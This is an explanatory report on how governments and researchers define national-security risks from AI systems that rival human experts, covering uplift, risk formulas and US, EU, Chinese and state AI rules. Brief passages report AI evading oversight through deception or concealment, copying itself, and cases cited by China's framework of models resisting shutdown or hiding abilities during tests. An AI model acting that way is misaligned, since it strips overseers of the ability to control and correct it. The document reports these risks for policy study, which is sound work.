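# National security and public safety risks from AI systems that match or surpass human skill in specific domains

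## When does skill at one task make an AI system a security risk?

Governments and AI developers treat some AI systems as risks to national security or public safety because they match or surpass human specialists at particular kinds of skilled work. The usual examples are hacking, codebreaking and biological design. A system can raise this concern without being generally intelligent. The risk depends on whether someone with access to the system can do damage that used to require a rare expert, or that no expert could have done.

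The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a fifteen-member body mandated by the US Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made an early official statement of the idea in its 2021 *Final Report*. The report opened with the belief that computers' growing ability to do work that needs human intelligence, and "in some instances exceed human performance", was changing the world. The commissioners reasoned that a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. They also expected cheap commercial AI to reach rogue states, terrorists and criminals. Their main remedy was for the United States to adopt AI faster than its rivals.

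### Imitating, matching and surpassing people

A machine can pass for a person without being able to do a person's job. By 2018, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), software could produce fake pictures, audio and video that people could not tell from the real thing. Such imitation has criminal uses, but a program's ability to write convincing prose about surgery does not make it able to operate. The statute that guided the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) treats imitation and problem-solving separately. According to NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, one clause of the statute's definition of AI covers systems designed to think or act like a human, and another covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning or learning.

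An AI system matches experts when it performs a task about as well as they do. Adding one more human specialist to the thousands who already exist would change little, but software runs in many copies at once, at any hour, and potentially for people whom no human specialist would agree to help.

Surpassing all experts is a much stronger condition, but people often call a system "superhuman" when it has only beaten the average specialist or the best of a small group. Draughts (checkers) is a rare case where a machine provably can't be beaten. In 2007 researchers calculated the best move for every relevant position, so no human or machine can improve on the result. Hardly any real work has a known limit on performance like this. A machine may also win because it is better at only one part of a task. CNAS attributes IBM Watson's 2011 victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* partly to its quicker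 reflexes on the buzzer.

An AI system that hacks as well as human experts gives an unskilled criminal an ability that was previously out of reach, but it mainly helps an intelligence service that already employs such experts work faster and at larger scale. A system better than every living hacker would let even the intelligence service carry out operations that its own staff could not.

### Single-task and general-purpose systems

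The famous victories of machines over people came from programs built for one task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the poker program Libratus defeated top professionals in 2017. Even DeepMind's AlphaZero, a single learning method applied to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, had to be trained from scratch for each game. Anyone who knew what such a program was built for knew roughly what it could be used to do. In 2021, NSCAI still described AI as having "narrow and deep competencies".

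The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. Using evidence published before December 2025, the report found that leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in subjects from law to graduate-level science. The accompanying press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), made the stronger claim that the systems had exceeded PhD-level experts on science benchmarks. The same systems failed at some basic tasks, a pattern researchers call "jagged" capability.

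A general-purpose model sold as an office assistant can therefore be dangerous in one respect, and its average score across many subjects is a poor guide to whether it is. The distinction between general-purpose and specialised systems is also not always clear. The *International AI Safety Report* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks in biology. But AlphaFold 3 cannot draft a contract or play chess, so for most security purposes it makes more sense to treat it as a specialised tool.

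### Dual use, uplift and the expert baseline

A technology is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, and nobody can remove the harmful use without impairing the beneficial one. NSCAI called AI the "quintessential" case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that systems that write working code also help people create malware. A hospital's engineer and a thief both begin by looking for the flaw in the hospital's software. Training a model to be worse at finding flaws would hurt the engineer too. This is one reason developers rely so much on safeguards such as refusals, filters and limits on access, which leave the skill in place and try to stop its harmful use.

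Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers can measure it by giving one group of people access to the system, withholding it from a comparable group, and comparing their results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other uses of the word. The research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute reserved it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the improvement of one model version over another. A new model could improve greatly on its predecessor and still add little to what a person can do with a search engine.

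The tools people "would otherwise have" are also changing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that the comparison group in uplift studies usually has internet access, and that search engines increasingly include AI. Measured uplift can therefore shrink even as people in both groups become more capable.

An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same test that the AI system takes. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing experiments, shows how much care it takes to set one. Its developers recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the subjects and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two attempted each task, under the same limits on time and computing power and with the same AI model to write the code. The best human attempt became the baseline. This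 is harder to beat than an average, but a system that beats it may still be worse than researchers who did not take the test.

A model's skill relative to experts can be a poor guide to its uplift, which is how much it adds to what a person can do. A beginner may be able to do far more with help from a model that scores below every specialist. If the main obstacle is money, materials or nerve, even a model that outscores every specialist may add almost nothing.

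### Why a chess program is harmless and a hacking program may not be

An AI system's skill creates a serious security risk only if four conditions hold together: the skill is scarce among people, it does harm in the wrong hands, it is cheap to copy once a machine has it, and defences against it are slow to adapt. Chess skill meets some of these conditions, since grandmasters are rare and chess software is cheap to copy. But machines have outplayed the best humans for decades without posing a security risk, because skill at chess is of no use for hurting anyone.

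The scarcity of a skill matters because an AI system that does what millions of people can already do changes little. When few people can do a task, the shortage of experts is itself a protection, and a good part of public safety depends on it, though nobody planned it that way. Few people can hack at a high level, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers, argues that AI tools reduce the time, cost and expertise that sophisticated cyber operations require.

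Two models with identical hacking scores can pose quite different risks, because how easily the skill spreads depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse customers and watch for misuse. An open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone can run and alter it. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a multiplier on expected harm. The multiplier is 1 for a model that the public can use through a company's servers, below 1 where the company restricts access, and potentially above 1 for open weights.

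Informed people disagree most about how quickly defenders can respond. If software companies repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, even a superb hacking program does limited damage, and it may do net good if the companies use it themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists, people who regard AI as a powerful but "normal" technology expect defensive systems to spread over the next couple of decades and keep the danger manageable. People who expect AI to far surpass human ability think defenders have much less time. The speed of defence probably differs by domain, since a browser can update itself overnight, while the control equipment in a water plant may stay in service for many years.

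### Risk as a product

The simplest way to put these considerations into numbers is to multiply:

*risk = people willing to attack × each one's chance of success × harm from each success*

In a hypothetical country, 200 people a year each attempt a certain attack once, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. If an AI system raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, expected successes rise to 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If each success kills 50 people, expected deaths rise from 1 to 10 a year. Each attempt would still have a 999 in 1,000 chance of failing, so testing the system with any one attacker would suggest that it hardly ever works.

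Anterola and colleagues use the same structure, with the number of attempts in place of the number of people. They subtract the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it, and add up the differences over all the routes an attack might take. For an attack that needs several steps in sequence, they calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances at each step, given that the earlier ones worked. A system with jagged capability might succeed at each of nine steps 90% of the time but at the tenth only 1% of the time, so it would complete the whole sequence about 0.4% of the time. Raising the success rate on the tenth step to 90% would increase that to about 35%. Either an improvement in that one skill or a human partner who already has it could produce this increase.

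Capability is only part of the risk, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue against the common practice of judging a model by its test scores alone. Their paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, models nine kinds of cyberattack using four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability of success, and the damage. No single factor drove the increase in risk across the nine. The experts they consulted disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. These quantities therefore need measuring more than the probability of success, which is the factor AI tests measure best.

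*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk of an epidemic started deliberately by an individual or very small group. It puts the annual probability at 0.15% without AI help and about 1% if future systems gave substantial help and nobody took countermeasures. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The higher probability is very uncertain, with a range of 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI help. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters gave broadly similar answers, with a median of 0.6% for the AI case. Their agreement is some evidence that the figures don't just reflect one person's unusual views, though all of them were judging an event with almost no history to check against.

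### What the product leaves out

Security analysts knew the weaknesses of this kind of formula long before they applied it to AI. After 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security and others scored terrorist risks by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, which correspond roughly to the willing attackers, their chance of success and the harm. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula ignores correlations among its terms and the way intelligent opponents adapt.

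The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) addressed the objection by comparing terrorism with natural disasters. Unlike earthquakes, terrorists may switch to another target when one is reinforced. Analysts who ignore this will overstate what the reinforcement achieved. Those who ignore deterrence will understate it, because some people give up when they see strong defences or expect arrest. The council still thought the three terms were a sensible way to organise information, but it rejected simply multiplying them.

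In the invented case, if the AI system makes the attack look easy, the number of willing people may grow from 200 to 600, raising expected successes to 0.6 a year. If defenders use the same system to find and close the weaknesses first, each attacker's chance of success may fall back to 1 in 10,000, and expected successes among the 600 drop to 0.06 a year. If the prospect of prison also discourages half of them, the figure is 0.03. Because the same system can increase the number of attackers and reduce each one's chance of success, testing it alone would not show the net effect.

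The product is also zero when there are no attackers, even though an AI system that runs part of an electricity grid could fail badly without anyone intending harm, or could act outside the limits its operators set in a way they cannot easily stop. The Federation of American Scientists therefore asks policymakers to specify whether they mean accident, deliberate misuse or loss of control before they debate remedies.

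### National security and public safety

The harm in the formula can be to national security or to public safety. National security covers the state's armed forces, its secrets, its ability to withstand other states, and critical infrastructure such as power and communications. Public safety concerns death, injury and loss among the public, whatever the cause. Laws in California and New York use a public safety measure when they require AI companies to guard against events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage.

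Some cases harm only national security or only public safety. A foreign intelligence service that secretly reads a navy's encrypted messages may do enormous damage to national security without injuring anyone, at least at first. A poisoning that kills sixty people is a public safety disaster even if no state was involved and the country's defences are not weakened.

Most of the cases that worry governments threaten both national security and public safety. An engineered epidemic would kill civilians and soldiers alike. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) observed that reliance on digital systems was turning personal and commercial vulnerabilities into potential national security weaknesses, since an enemy can reach a country through its companies' computers and its citizens' data. A break-in at a water company is a crime if a gang does it for ransom, but closer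 to an act of war if a foreign military is responsible. In the first hours, the engineers trying to restore the supply may not be able to tell which it was.

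## How has the United States government defined the risk?

Two US presidents have used executive orders to define what makes an AI model dangerous enough to concern the federal government. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. Joe Biden's definition, from October 2023, was public and covered weapons of mass destruction, hacking and escape from human control. Donald Trump's, from June 2026, covers only hacking, and the test for it is classified.

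### The 2023 definition, clause by clause

Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), created a legal category called the "dual-use foundation model". A model needed broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses to qualify. Such models would also "generally" have learned by self-supervision, which means predicting missing parts of their data instead of studying examples labelled by people, but this was not a requirement.

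These requirements focused the definition on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and excluded single-purpose programs such as chess engines. They also excluded some programs that could be dangerous. For example, a model trained only on genetic sequences does not have broad training data and may also be too small to qualify, even if it outperforms every biologist at its one task.

The central test was whether the model showed "high levels of performance" at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or could easily be modified to do so. A model that helped thieves steal large sums from banks could qualify even if nobody got hurt. The words about modification matter because extra training can bring out skills that a model did not show on release, but the definition did not specify how easy the modification had to be.

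They gave three examples of "high levels of performance" that use quite different standards, but they set no score or expert baseline.

The weapons example is a test of uplift, meaning how much a model helps people do something. A model qualified by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its own score against professional chemists would not determine whether it qualified.

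For hacking, the definition covered models that could enable powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. A model that could break into only one brand of router would not qualify. The definition did not require that the model help amateurs, so it included models useful only to a foreign intelligence service.

The remaining example, evasion of human control or oversight through deception or concealment, does not require an attacker. The word "permitting" leaves open who would do the evading, so the example could describe either a model that hides its conduct from its operators or a person who uses a model to evade oversight.

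The order introduced its examples with "such as by," so the list was open-ended. A model that could break widely used encryption would presumably have qualified too, though the order did not mention codebreaking.

### Why a model counted even with safeguards

The definition covered a model even if its developer had added technical safeguards to keep users from accessing the dangerous abilities. For example, a company could not take a model out of the category by training it to refuse questions about nerve agents.

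The White House did not say why the definition measured what a model could do even if the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the order's reporting rules suggest a reason. Companies had to disclose who held a model's weights, or parameters, and how they protected them. A thief who copied the weights could remove the refusals, just as users of an open-weight model can. Under this definition, officials could assess a model's capabilities separately from how well the company contained it.

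### What companies had to report

Companies developing models in this category had a legal duty to tell the government about their training plans, their security, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. Biden imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Until official testing guidance existed, the results had to include any tests of whether a model could help non-state groups with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

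Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for ability. Until the Commerce Department wrote other criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. This covered specialised biology models that the formal definition seems to leave out. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

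These were duties to report. A company did not need permission to release a model, whatever its tests had shown.

### The October 2024 memorandum and the end of the 2023 order

Biden's order made companies report their own tests. A year later, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, set up voluntary government testing. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, would test models before release to see whether they could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could act autonomously. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's codebreaking and electronic intelligence agency, would develop classified tests of models' hacking ability.

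The Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, was to test models for nuclear and radiological risks. Its testers would examine them as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might improve their performance. Testing after extra training put into practice the 2023 wording about models that someone could easily modify.

The memorandum also added to the list of dangerous abilities. The AI Safety Institute was to look for models that could automate the development of other dangerous models. Agencies had to consider what AI might recover from redacted or anonymised records, because AI systems had already extracted previously inaccessible information from such records. The White House also wanted a plan for classified tests of models' abilities in biology and chemistry, with precautions so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development.

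Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He left NSM-25 in force for another sixteen months. During that time, the government had written instructions for testing dual-use foundation models but had revoked the order that defined the term. In May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology still had the definition, word for word, in its online glossary under *dual-use foundation model*.

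### The 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, two months after the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Much of the order concerns defence. It requires federal agencies to strengthen their own systems and help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools. The Treasury runs a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

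Section 3 of the order told officials to write a definition, giving them 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not explain what makes a capability advanced. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) concluded that the meaning would have to come from the classified process.

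The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials, but it is not entirely clear what the NSA director determines. Grammatically, the words refer to the threshold, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the NSA's job that way. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes the sentence to mean that the director rules on each model. The difference may be small in practice, since whoever sets a secret threshold largely decides which models meet it.

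A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. An offer of three days' access would also fit the wording. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the White House called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May after Trump and his advisers had doubts and technology executives objected. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* lists the shorter period as the only notable change in the version Trump signed.

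Section 3 ends with a clause stating that it must not be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section, not their powers under other laws. Within weeks, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

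Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

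### Memorandum 11 and the change of name

Three days after the June order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which cancelled NSM-25. It governs the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and mostly addresses the danger that they will have too little AI or lose what they have. Agencies must adopt the most advanced models quickly and buy from several suppliers. Their contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system that military personnel depend on. Biden's definition of the risk had included models that escape their operators' control, and Memorandum 11 adds the possibility that a supplier switches a model off.

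Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from governance first to adoption first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service. Some technical caution remains, since agencies must use systems they can monitor and correct, and the NSA must help write standard testing methods.

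The public text contains no replacement for NSM-25's instructions to test commercial models for biological, chemical and nuclear danger before release, though a classified annex may address this. The testing did not depend entirely on NSM-25. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that now does this work, has voluntary agreements with major developers that cover biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

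On 29 September 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the change is meant to reflect the technology's promise and growing capabilities. A week earlier, Trump had complained to the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

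MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so the new term also applies to a program that recommends films. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people at nearly everything, and the order is not a finding that such a system exists.

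The order does not change statutes or earlier documents, including Executive Order 14409. It gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a legal definition of the new term. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* points out that, until Congress changes the statutes, the law applies to the same systems as before.

### The two main orders compared

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
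|---|---|---|
| Domains | CBRN weapons, hacking, evasion of human control, and other tasks that pose a serious risk | Hacking |
| What brings a model in | Computing power used in training, until Commerce set other criteria | Result on a classified test |
| Who decides | Commerce Department, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence chief | NSA director, after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials |
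| What is public | The definition, the computing thresholds and the list of required reports | The order, but not the test, the threshold or the framework |
| What is compulsory for developers | Reports on training, security and test results | Nothing |

Neither order made a company wait for approval. The larger practical difference is that one order used a published computing threshold and the other a secret test. De Mooy notes that computing power is easy to measure and that a developer knows the figure before training begins. But a company can arrange its training to stay just under the threshold, and more efficient methods achieve the same ability with less computing. A small amount of additional training can also make a model more dangerous without pushing it over the threshold.

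A direct test of hacking skill avoids these problems, but developers cannot predict the result. Older rules for dual-use technology offer a possible compromise. De Mooy observes that US officials have long published the encryption strengths and hardware speeds that make a product subject to export controls, while keeping their methods of assessment classified.

### Is the narrower definition an improvement?

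The best argument for concentrating on hacking is that early access does some immediate good. A software company that gets a powerful model a month before criminals do can use it to find and repair flaws in its own software, whereas a hospital given a month's access to a model with dangerous biological knowledge would still not have a vaccine.

*Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* gives the separate views of two Council on Foreign Relations fellows, Ferren and Nguyen. Ferren sees the order as an attempt to give defenders a head start, but he expects the head start to be hard to use because finding flaws is often easier than getting everyone to install the repairs. Nguyen warns that if the order covers too broad a category of models, it would overwhelm the few people able to evaluate them, while too narrow a category would let dangerous abilities through untested.

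The order also works quickly and costs industry little. Officials had two months to produce the framework, whereas Congress might have taken years to pass a law. In Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, one contributor welcomes a process that handles the cyber risk without regulation and lets developers know what to expect. It is doubtful, however, that developers who have not seen the framework know what to expect.

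The most common objection to the scope is that it leaves out biology. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, broadly welcomed the order, but its researcher Theo Bearman argues in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI* (Rosen and O'Brien) that the designation should also take account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and of AI that speeds up AI research. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), thinks similar arrangements could follow for CBRN weapons and explosives.

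CAISI's voluntary agreements weaken this objection, as does a voluntary accord on biological and chemical threats that six AI companies signed at the White House in September. Officials can still learn that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, but that finding would not make the model a covered frontier model, however serious the help.

O'Brien also points out that a model kept inside a company might never come up for review, because the 30-day period is tied to a planned release to partners. Companies often use their strongest models internally long before release, and they never release some of them.

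Hickok objects to the secrecy, though she accepts that a classified test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives congressional auditors no role. Regulators of medicines and vehicles, by contrast, work from published criteria and leave records that courts can examine. Secrecy is easier to justify for the test questions than for basic facts such as how many models the NSA has reviewed. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

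This makes it hard to judge how much companies' ability to decline matters. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Ferren expects the leading American laboratories to take part, if only to head off stricter rules. CSIS points out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. Any gap is therefore more likely to be among other developers, including foreign ones, whose models may soon have the same hacking skills.

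Some critics instead fear that companies will not really be free to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thinks the review periods and the list of trusted partners could become requirements in practice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a reporter that officials might use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. A statute could define companies' obligations and limit what officials may do to them. Trump's order can do neither for long, because the next president can revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

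## Which domains do governments name most often?

Hacking is the only danger in President Trump's 2026 definition. Most other authorities have longer lists, nearly all of which add biological and chemical weapons. Most also add loss of control over the AI system itself. The authorities agree much less on whether to include nuclear weapons, the manipulation of public opinion and damage to critical infrastructure.

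### Definitions in law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". This risk must come specifically from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the model. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

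The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition compares models with other models rather than with human experts, a leading model could legally count as posing systemic risk even if it were worse at chemistry than an ordinary chemist. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such capabilities. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order.

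Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, who compared legal definitions of AI for Aspen Digital, criticize both parts of this test. They object, as others have, that a model can improve without more computing power. They also find the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" vague. Discrimination and error are risks of advanced models but also of much older and simpler software, and negotiators argued over whether the phrase covers them.

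The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes some way towards settling this. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the Act itself obliges them to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), companies that follow the code must always assess four risks, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines as follows:

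- CBRN risk is the risk of enabling attacks or accidents, whether by making weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain or by making them much more harmful.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

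The European code's CBRN clause is broader than the one in Biden's order, which concerned help for non-experts. It would also cover a model that helped a skilled weapons scientist make a deadlier weapon. Companies must also look for other risks, and the examples in the code's appendix, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, include risks to privacy, democratic processes and animal welfare.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done at least one of the following:

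- given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

These conditions leave out a lot. If criminals used a model to steal $10 million from each of 200 companies in unrelated thefts, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. If a gang closely directs a model to shut down a hospital network, the attack falls outside the cyberattack clause because people are supervising the model. Such human-directed hacking is a central concern of Trump's order. The law also excludes harm from information a model gives if the public could get much the same information elsewhere, which is a rough legal version of uplift.

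New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law and adopt that law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Any such threshold is arbitrary, and these put a poisoning with 51 victims in the same category as a pandemic with millions. But they give companies and courts something definite to check, which the European definition of systemic risk does not. The dollar threshold matters most for hacking. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost $10 billion, though the attack is not known to have killed anyone.

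### Lists without the force of law

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The renaming changed the institute's public emphasis more than its testing, which had covered hacking, chemistry and biology from the start. Its researchers also continued to study loss of control and AI's influence on people, neither of which was among the government's examples.

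The *International AI Safety Report 2026* became narrower in a similar way. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition keeps to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. It has eight headings in three groups:

- malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks;
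- malfunctions: reliability and loss of control;
- systemic risks: effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

In this report, "systemic" refers to the effects of widespread use across society, so biological weapons belong to a different group, although EU law treats them as a systemic risk. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the report's advisers, but it is not an official statement of any government's position. The list of nominators includes China, India and the United Kingdom but not the United States.

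China has the broadest list of domains. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the third version of its framework in September 2026 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

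Each version has added dangers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that loss of control first appeared in the 2024 version, whose drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version described a sudden leap in intelligence that might precede loss of control. It also added the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025).

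TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has much more about agents and robots, and it cites cases of models that resisted shutdown or hid their abilities during tests. It lists three hacking risks: more people can carry out attacks, defences based on fixed rules fall behind, and agents may start attacks that nobody ordered.

The South Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (OhmyNews) notes that the Chinese list also includes "cognitive warfare" and threats to the state's ideology, which American lists omit. It also cites a clause that treats other countries' export controls on AI technology as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. American officials use the same controls as a security measure.

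### Counting the domains

The table compares nine documents. A tick means the document's definition or main list of risks names the domain as a danger. Only the definition counts for the two US executive orders, and only the headings count for the *International AI Safety Report*.

| Document | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear and radiological | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation | Military use | Critical infrastructure |
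|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| White House accord (September 2026) | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| EU *Code of Practice for GPAI* | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| UK AI Security Institute announcement (2025) | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| China's framework, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
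| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| California SB 53 (2025) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| **Total out of nine** | **8** | **8** | **5** | **9** | **7** | **3** | **0** | **2** |

Cyber comes first with nine, followed by biological and chemical weapons with eight each and loss of control with seven.

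Some of the ticks involve judgement. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the White House accord commits companies to track their models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats and to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The table counts the hacking commitment as loss of control. China's ticks for CBRN weapons come from version 2.0, and its tick for infrastructure comes from a warning in version 3.0 that connected vehicles, robots and production lines could fail together.

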